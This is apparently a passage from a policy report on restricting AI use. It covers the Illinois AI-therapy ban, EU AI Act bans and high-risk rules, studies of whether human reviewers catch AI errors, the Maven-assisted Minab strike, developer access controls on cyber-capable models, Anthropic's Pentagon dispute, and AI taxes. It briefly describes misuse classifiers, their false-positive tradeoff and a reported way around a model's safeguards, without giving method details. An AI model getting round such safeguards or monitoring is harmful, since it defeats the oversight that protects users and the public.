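No individual or company may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer therapy or psychotherapy services" to the public in Illinois, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts the services. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork but may not let it counsel clients, make independent therapeutic decisions, or "detect emotions or mental states".

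A therapist who wants AI to help with notes from a recorded session must first tell the client in writing what the tool is for and get the client's consent. Agreeing to a company's general terms of use doesn't count as consent. An AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

Violators face a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, which a state department sets after a hearing. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a chatbot treats 1,000 people, the maximum could be $10,000 or $10 million, depending on how the department counts.

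The ban's scope is also uncertain. The law's definition of therapy includes any service to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, which could cover many conversations with an ordinary chatbot. But the law exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. A company that sells an "AI therapist" is clearly covered, while one that sells a general assistant probably isn't, even if its customers discuss the same problems with it.

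No penalties have been widely reported so far, but some companies have reacted to the ban. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Ash, a therapy app, was turning away users in Illinois with a message urging them to write to their legislators. Another app, Earkick, had changed the description of its chatbot from an "empathetic AI counselor" to a "chatbot for self care", though it may have changed little beyond its advertising.

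### Europe's prohibited practices

The EU's AI Act bans a longer list of uses and threatens much larger fines. Article 5 began with eight prohibited practices, which have been illegal since February 2, 2025:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting weaknesses such as age or disability
- social scoring, which means rating people on their behavior and treating them badly in unrelated settings
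- predicting that someone will commit a crime from their personality or profile alone
- collecting facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions at work or school
- sorting people by race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions

Two more bans took effect on December 2, 2026, after an outcry that January over users getting Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The first, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), prohibits marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexual material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The second covers material showing child sexual abuse.

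Under the Act's wording, both providers and deployers can break the ban. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, while a deployer uses the system at work. A teenager who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photograph is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal use, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows in its marked-up text. That case falls under national criminal law instead. Read literally, the ban also covers general image generators, which gives their developers a strong reason to install filters.

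The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore owe €700 million.

Some of the Act's bans depend on consent or purpose. The new ban on intimate images applies only without consent. Police may use live facial recognition to look for missing people or suspects in certain serious crimes, and employers may infer emotions for medical or safety reasons. *Chapter II*, an online guide to the Act, therefore goes too far in saying that no assessment, documentation or consent can make a prohibited practice lawful.

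Most of these bans cover a combination of tool, person and place. In an example from the European Commission's guidelines, a call center may not use voice analysis to track its employees' emotions, but it may use the same software to analyze its customers' emotions if it meets the conditions for high-risk systems. *Prohibited practices*, published by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment. A company with a borderline product may therefore hold it back even if a court would allow it.

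No fines under Article 5 of the EU AI Act have been widely reported. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would impose them. The bans may still have deterred companies, but few businesses in Europe were selling social scores beforehand, so it is hard to know how much the bans have prevented.

### Conditions for high-risk uses

The Act allows many more uses under certain conditions. *EU AI Act prohibited practices* describes four tiers, with high-risk systems just below the banned ones. Most AI systems are in the bottom tier, where the Act imposes almost no duties.

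A use can be high-risk because the AI is part of a product that already needs outside safety checks, such as a medical device or an elevator. It can also be high-risk because it appears in Annex III, a list covering eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections.

Some systems that do minor tasks within those eight areas are exempt from the high-risk category. To qualify, a system must do a narrow procedural job, improve work that a person has finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepare material for someone else to assess. It must also pose no significant risk. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their job performance or reliability.

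The provider does most of the compliance work before the system reaches customers. It must identify the risks, check the quality of the data, write technical documentation and instructions, and design the system so that it keeps logs and a person can oversee it. It must then certify that the system complies. For most uses in Annex III, the provider does this itself, without waiting for a regulator's approval. The delay therefore depends on how long the company takes, which may be very little time if it is careless.

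A deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. An employer must tell its workers before it uses such a system on them. Public bodies and some private ones must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. Breaking these rules can cost either party up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover. The duties for Annex III uses start in December 2027, after the 16-month postponement described in *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

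The category depends on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This is why the same model can be regulated in one job and free in another. If a company sells a language model to summarize restaurant reviews, it has almost no duties under these rules. If it sells the model to decide who gets a loan, it has all of them, although not one weight in the model has changed. (The Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, which apply whatever the model's use.)

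### A chatbot that screens job applicants

A general-purpose chatbot has no single purpose, so it tests this boundary. Suppose that a company advertises a job, and that the applicants and the recruiter all use the same chatbot. The Act would probably treat their requests like this:

| Request | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant asks it to improve a CV | No duties for the applicant | Personal use |
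| The recruiter asks it to draft the advertisement | Not high-risk | It evaluates nobody |
| The recruiter asks it to copy names and dates into a spreadsheet | Not high-risk | Narrow procedural task |
| The recruiter asks it to rank 200 applicants | High-risk | It evaluates and profiles candidates |
| The recruiter asks it to judge from video whether applicants are nervous | Banned | It infers emotions in the workplace, which the Commission takes to include hiring |

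Ranking the applicants is the difficult case. The chatbot's developer sold it as a general assistant, so it never put a hiring system on the market. Under Article 25, a business that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The recruiter's employer would have to document how the chatbot was built and tested, which it has no way of knowing by itself. The developer must help with this unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, for example by forbidding hiring decisions in its terms.

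For a general chatbot, the conditions come close to a ban. They push employers toward specialist hiring software whose vendor has done the paperwork, even if it runs on the same model. That might be good, because the vendor will have tested the software on job applications. But it is debatable whether typing one request into a chat window changes a system's purpose, and nobody outside the company would know that the recruiter had typed it.

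New York City's experience suggests that employers may comply poorly with such conditions. Since 2023, the city has required employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias and to publish the results. Researchers who checked 391 employers found that only 18 had posted an audit. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does so. The other 373 may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that their tool left recruiters enough discretion to fall outside the law. The researchers could not tell which, and the city would not have been able to either.

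### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Lawmakers who want to allow a use but distrust the AI often require a human decision. Since 2025, California has required a physician or other qualified clinician to make the decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. The EU requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and in most cases two people must separately confirm a match from remote facial recognition before anyone acts on it. Such rules give the affected person someone to appeal to and make a particular person responsible, but they reduce mistakes only if the reviewer notices the AI's errors.

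In the 2025 paper *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington tested how biased AI recommendations affect people's hiring choices. They had 528 people choose among candidates for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. The main candidates were equally qualified but differed in race. People who had no AI, or an unbiased one, chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI favored one race, participants favored that race too, in up to 90 percent of cases.

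The candidates were equally qualified, so no single recommendation looked wrong. The bias showed only across many decisions, and a reviewer sees them one at a time. An employer is more likely to find the bias by comparing how the system ranks different groups of applicants, which doesn't require a reviewer.

In a medical experiment that year, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of the physicians, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors that a reviewer could have caught. This group scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the others, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only those three cases, accuracy on them fell by about 28 points. The trial was small, and written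 cases leave out much of what a physician learns from a patient, but the training did not prevent the flawed advice from lowering the physicians' scores.

Experience helps more. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with what they believed were an AI's suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Even they did much worse than the physicians in the earlier Utah example, who caught nine in ten dangerous prescriptions.

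The design of the review also affects how many errors people catch. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. Those who had to correct any error they flagged were more likely to let errors through, presumably because flagging one meant more work. Paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. An employer that makes staff justify overruling the AI, but not agreeing with it, may also make them more likely to let errors through.

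Reviewers may also lose the skill that makes their review useful. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the clinics began using it for some procedures. The share in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28 to 22 percent. The procedures were not randomly assigned, so something else may explain the drop. But if the effect is real, a rule that requires a human to decide could become less effective the longer it is in force.

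Ben Green, a researcher who examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms, argued in 2022 that such rules can do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to use. He proposed that agencies show, before adopting a system, that it is appropriate and that the planned oversight works. This seems right where agencies can test the oversight in advance, by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, because testing is a small burden compared with discovering after adoption that reviewers miss most errors.

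### Targeting in the Iran war

Military targeting is the hardest case, because a reviewer's mistake can kill many people and an enemy may leave little time for review. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes. Under US military doctrine, commanders decide whether to strike a target and must distinguish military from civilian sites, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

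The American military plans strikes with the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. The software also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and suggests munitions and a direction of attack. When the United States went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, its forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

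Many people can review different targets simultaneously, and planners can review some before a war begins, so this average does not mean that anyone approved a strike in 86 seconds. If each of 1,000 targets needed 30 minutes of one person's attention, 21 people working at any given time could finish in a day. The number of reviewers and the quality of their information matter more than the interval between strikes.

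On that first day, Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The US military has not officially accepted responsibility, and President Trump at first blamed Iran. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. The officials cited bad intelligence, outdated satellite images, and too much reliance on Maven. American databases still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although walls had separated the school from the base by about 2017. Maven returned the site as a recommended target for the first day. Some users had expected Maven to flag outdated records, though it is unclear why.

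Others blame people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old and new images. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

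A third account, in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), is that the military's targeting platform contained warnings to recheck old intelligence, and officials repeatedly ignored them for "expediency", according to three sources who spoke to CNN. This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account, in which users wrongly expected the software to warn them, unless the warnings were in a different program or only some users saw them.

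The defense of the software is partly convincing. American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because of outdated maps, with no AI involved. The record for Minab had also been wrong for years. One analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Slower planning on the day would not by itself have alerted anyone to that note.

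But speed removed some of the remaining chances to find the error. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and Bloomberg's sources said that the pace of the attack left less time for further checks. The military had also made cuts of about 90 percent to the teams that try to prevent civilian deaths. The team at Central Command, which ran the war, had shrunk from ten people to one. To examine all 1,000 targets on the first day, that person would have had to work for 24 hours and spend no more than 86 seconds on each. Nobody on those teams reviewed Minab before the launch.

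Almost everyone involved maintains that a human approved the strike. If so, the rule requiring a human decision was followed and failed anyway. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control. A reviewer who sees only the database entry that the AI used can add very little. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, so a rule requiring one independent, recent source for each target might have prevented the strike. It would also have slowed the campaign, which some commanders would consider unacceptable in a war.

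Central Command has since tightened its procedures for rechecking planned targets. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), the military and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence. Maven still can't correct the databases it draws on. The changes also give the AI a larger part in checking its own recommendations, so a reviewer who was already reassured when Maven raised no warning may now be even more so.

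### Evidence for relaxing a rule

If a legislature restricts a use because it is unsure how dangerous the use is, the restriction should help it find out. Of the three forms, conditions do this best, provided they require records. Providers of high-risk systems in the EU will have to monitor how their systems perform in use and report serious incidents, including deaths and violations of fundamental rights. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends similar reporting of harms after deployment, and more generally favors policies that generate evidence for later decisions.

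The EU has also made its conditions easier to relax than its bans. The Commission can act on its own to remove a use from Annex III if the use no longer poses a significant risk and removal would not weaken overall protection. Removing a practice from the bans in Article 5 requires a new law.

Even good records can miss the most important mistakes. If a hiring system wrongly rejects a strong applicant, the employer never finds out how well that person would have done the job. Employers could fix this by interviewing a random sample of low-ranked applicants, but the Act does not require it.

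A ban produces almost no evidence about the use it prevents. Nobody may offer Illinois residents an AI therapist, so the state can learn whether one can be safe only from evidence gathered elsewhere. In a Dartmouth College trial of a therapy chatbot with 210 participants, published in 2025, symptoms among users with depression fell by about half on average, much more than in a comparison group still waiting for access. Evidence could also come from Utah, which allows mental health chatbots on conditions such as telling users they are talking to an AI. The Illinois law has no exception for research, though a trial with recruited volunteers might not count as offering therapy to the public. A ban on a use that is wrong in itself, such as making sexual images of people without their consent, doesn't need this kind of evidence.

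Rules that require a human to make the decision could produce excellent evidence but usually don't, because a signature shows only that someone approved the decision. The useful evidence, as in Utah's pilots, is a log of where reviewers disagreed with the AI and what happened afterward.

California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. For the American military, no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public accounting after grave civilian harm, as Brian Hudson (2026) points out in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*. Analysts normally review a notable strike in depth soon afterward, but nobody had begun a review of the Minab strike by early July, according to CNN's sources, cited in Egypt Independent. In the month after the strike, the Pentagon made Maven a program of record, which gives it long-term status and funding.

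Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. The military could run the improved checks on those targets and count how many they flag. That count would give a first estimate of how often its reviewers had approved a target they should have questioned.

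## Limits that AI developers set on release and use

An AI developer can restrict the use of its own models without waiting for a law. If it keeps a model's weights private, customers don't receive a copy and instead send requests to computers that the developer or a cloud company runs. The developer therefore decides who gets an account, which requests the model refuses, and when access ends.

Developers train their models to refuse some requests. They also add classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers for signs of misuse. A classifier can block a request or send it to a weaker model.

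A developer can quickly end access to its models. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, says that the company could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, although it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people.

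### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI staged a release in 2019 without this kind of control. In February it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a one-sentence prompt into a passable news story. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published only a small version, about a twelfth the size of the full model. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

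OpenAI published the weights of each version of GPT-2, so it could not take any version back. It controlled only the timing, and it lost that control in August 2019, when two recent graduates of Brown University used about $50,000 worth of computing to train and publish their own copy of the full model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. Many researchers had thought the danger was exaggerated, and they were probably right about GPT-2. With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights private and ran a waiting list for accounts until late 2021.

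### Project Glasswing

Anthropic was much stricter with Claude Mythos Preview, the model it withheld from the public in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says it did so because the model could find unknown security flaws and write working attacks on them, mostly by itself. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it.

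People who fix software and people who break into it both start by finding the flaws. Anthropic wanted defenders to find them before attackers had an equally good model, so it let 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, use its model, along with more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

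Anthropic published a 244-page description of Mythos Preview, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Most outsiders could not test the model and had to take much of the description on trust. But the maintainers of OpenBSD and FFmpeg had patched the flaws Anthropic reported to them, which is good evidence that those flaws were real. The independent developer Simon Willison accepted Anthropic's reasoning for restricting access to the model on the day of the announcement (Willison 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

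By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Finding flaws had become easier than the work that remained, which was to confirm each one, tell the maintainer, write a fix, and get users to install it. Until users install it, a published fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw is.

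CyberScoop cites a joint report in which three security organizations expected attackers using AI to outpace defenders' patching in the near term. CyberScoop also reports that Claude Security, a tool Anthropic built on a public model, had helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. At that rate, 10,000 patches would take about 14 weeks, and flaws deep in an operating system probably take longer than average to patch.

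On June 2, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organizations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Each new member had to meet security requirements first, presumably because anyone who broke into a member's account could also use the model.

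### Telling defenders from attackers

A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and offered Glasswing members an upgrade to Mythos 5. The two are the same model with different safeguards, as *Behold Mythos!* explains. When someone asked Fable a risky question about cybersecurity or biology, its safeguards passed the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected this to also divert some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

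Blocking attackers without also blocking honest users is hard when attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of every million cybersecurity requests come from attackers, and a classifier catches 99 percent of those while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. For every million requests, it will block 99 from attackers and about 10,000 from honest users. Making it less sensitive would block far fewer honest requests but let more attackers through.

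Checking who a customer is can help developers decide whether to allow a request that could be either legitimate or criminal. A penetration tester, whom a company hires to attack its own systems, sends many of the same requests as a criminal but can show a contract and a professional certificate.

Axios reported that by June OpenAI was already vetting security researchers and organizations and giving those it approved a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. They could use it to look for bugs, study malware and work out how attacks had been built.

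Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5 again in August, partly through products from other security companies, and set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). On October 6, it moved Glasswing's members into a larger program with three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules:

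| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analyzing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorized attacks on a company's systems | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
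| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None, because the US government takes part in each review |

Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Most members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A security firm needs separate approval to use Claude for client work, and it may not yet sell a product in which clients prompt the model themselves.

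In six months, access to a Mythos model with relaxed safeguards expanded from about 50 chosen organizations to any individual with a paid account, a passport and a convincing description of their security work. This is staged deployment, but the test for each stage is looser than the one Utah uses for prescriptions. Anthropic said in April that a general release would require better safeguards, but did not specify how good they had to be.

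### The release pause of November 2026

In the November essay announcing the delay in pretraining, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which still fell short of the standard he thought more capable models would need. The company had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

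The six-week delay applies to training, while the release pause has a condition for ending but no date. Press reports confused the two. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay in public release, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also treats the training delay as a release pause.

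The pause applied to new models, so existing customers kept their access. Fable 5.2, released earlier that month, stayed on sale, as did Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and approved security teams could still use Mythos 5.2. Businesses that had never used AI could still adopt the models on sale, so the pause held back new capabilities without limiting how widely people could use existing ones.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell when Anthropic has met its condition, because Amodei, as Johnson quotes him, gave no error rate or test score that the classifiers must reach. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have employee-like access to the company's models and may be able to tell, but Anthropic still makes the decision.

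Nolan reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Its shares rose by about 7 percent after the essay appeared, which is weak evidence that investors did not expect the delays to cost much. The rise reflects only one morning's trading, and it followed a weekend of rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough against encryption.

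### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Developers can also limit use by contract, which matters most when they cannot easily monitor what a customer does. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Claude was the first frontier model on the US government's classified networks, and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025.

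Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on a later court opinion to reconstruct what happened next. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused two days later.

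Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries, although the Pentagon could have simply bought its AI elsewhere. He announced the designation in late February and made the formal determination on March 3. Three days later, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The government argues that a supplier should not set military policy. Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, and commanders are responsible for how they do it. If every supplier added its own conditions, an officer planning an operation would have to know the terms of use for every piece of software involved.

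The Pentagon also worried that Claude might fail when it was needed. Emil Michael, an under secretary, noted that Anthropic could alter the model's guardrails and weights. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and wrote that the episode raised concern that Anthropic might make its software stop working. According to press reports in the court record, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

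Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It suggested the episode with the executive was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

Anthropic's bans on using Claude for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance have different justifications. A developer has tested its model more than anyone and may know better than its customer how often the model makes mistakes, so refusing to supply it for autonomous weapons is like an engine maker refusing to certify a car engine for aircraft. Claude might work very well for surveillance, so the government has a stronger argument there that elected officials should decide. An "any lawful use" term would not permit illegal surveillance, so the ban matters only where the law allows something that Anthropic would still call mass surveillance.

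The courts have reached opposite results, partly because Hegseth relied on two laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation he made under one of them, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with it (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

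On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority read the law to cover anyone able to manipulate a product so that it stops working. It accepted that Anthropic meant well but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It applied the definition even though Claude has no kill switch, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and the military cannot use the same version forever. It also rejected the claim of retaliation, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety.

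Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceptive acts such as sabotage, not a contractor openly enforcing restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny (2026), *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Seventeen former officials, including former national security advisors Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, supported the request. They argued that the Pentagon had never explained why it should have mass domestic surveillance or how it could conduct it lawfully (Vincent (2026), *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). On November 20, Morse wrote that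 the full court would probably agree to a rehearing (Morse (2026), *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now the designation stands, and neither the Pentagon nor its contractors may use Claude for Pentagon work.

The Washington ruling treats a supplier's control over its model as a security risk, but staged access depends on that control. A supplier that can retrain, restrict or withdraw a model can stop a criminal from using it, but could also leave an army without a tool mid-operation. Customers that cannot accept that risk will look for suppliers with fewer conditions.

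By June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Anthropic's refusal therefore did little to keep AI out of the military, and its two prohibitions will remain in force there only if the new suppliers insist on similar ones.

The 180 days ran out on September 2, but more than a week later the Pentagon still expected to need until October to move all its classified work off Claude (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Some deployments take much longer to reverse than others. Anthropic could withdraw Fable from the public in an evening, while the Pentagon needed more than six months to stop using Claude. In the economic models of adoption, a technology is either reversible or not, so this difference doesn't appear.

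### Who decides and who gets in

A developer that limits its own product has a stake in deciding when it is safe to release. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that it and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop" the safeguards it would need for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities. It released Fable 5 seven days later. Anthropic says that its own staff, outside groups and the American and British governments had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether the work was nearly finished on June 2 or the company lowered its standard.

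The company also had money at stake. Axios pointed out that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI sell hacking tools while keeping them from criminals, at a time when both were considering going public. News that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises its abilities.

A government can overrule the developer, but the June 12 order was a poor way to do it. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said this method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. This is one side's account, but if it is accurate, an official replaced the company's judgment with one that had even less published evidence behind it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows that the company later restored access.

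Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that requiring companies to publish their safety practices is no longer enough. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over work like Glasswing. As of the October program, Anthropic still makes most of the decisions itself.

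A restriction by one company also loses much of its value once a rival releases an equivalent. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. By August, OpenAI's Astra had reached a level that OpenAI considered critical. As with GPT-2, the developer controls the timing only until someone else catches up, so Glasswing's benefit depends on how many flaws defenders fix before then.

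Amodei believes restraint can spread from one company to others. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Anthropic's and OpenAI's access programs for security work look alike, but OpenAI was already vetting users while Anthropic was still designing its formal program, so each company may have influenced the other.

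Restricted access also gives an advantage to those who have it. Glasswing's launch partners included CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which sell security products and could use Mythos months before most of their competitors. Axios reported that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. About 200 organizations had Mythos in early June, at most about 0.1% of that number.

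The advantage is smaller where everyone uses the same software. If a Glasswing member finds a flaw in Linux, the fix also protects a rural hospital that isn't a member, once the hospital installs it. But nobody will have checked the program that a contractor wrote for that hospital 15 years ago. The October tiers help because the hospital's own security staff can now apply and expect an answer in two days.

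Foreign organizations have another reason to worry. A European power company that wants Specialized Access must pass a review involving the US government, which in June ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user.

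## Taxes on AI use and limits on the computing it runs on

Developers' access rules, permits and bans all determine who may use a model and for what. They don't limit how much work AI does in total, which matters most if the worry is mass job loss or the gradual handover that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A government could limit that total by making inference, the computing used to produce every answer, more expensive or harder to get, without having to rule on each application.

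When the price rises, each firm decides which uses are still worth paying for, so no official has to compare a hospital's chatbot with a bank's. Acemoglu and Lensman's tax is much more demanding for a government, because it requires an estimate of the damage in every sector. The usual unit for a simpler tax is the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. According to an article in The American Prospect, developers already count tokens to bill their largest customers.

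### Taxes that respond to job losses

In August 2026, three House Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would tax AI tokens. Large AI companies would pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their revenue from AI services, whichever is more, and the rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 percent (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). The money would pay for jobs in areas such as housing construction and child care. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists many other designs, from water fees for data centers to a tax on layoffs.

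A flat tax on tokens falls equally on AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (Calero, 2026) instead proposes a tax on deployment that starts at a certain level of capability and rises as capability increases. Calero reasons that more powerful systems are more likely to do a whole job, while weaker ones help someone do it. Calero isn't sure of this, and would prefer a flat rate if the evidence showed that job losses follow the total amount of inference, or no tax if it showed that AI isn't replacing workers at all.

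Choi and Connell start from the same uncertainty in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (2026). In their model, a tax designed for a world where AI replaces workers does large damage if AI instead makes workers more valuable, and vice versa. They would raise the tax when AI raises unemployment or real wages fall, and lower it when wages rise, possibly until it becomes a subsidy.

| | Calero | Choi and Connell |
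|---|---|---|
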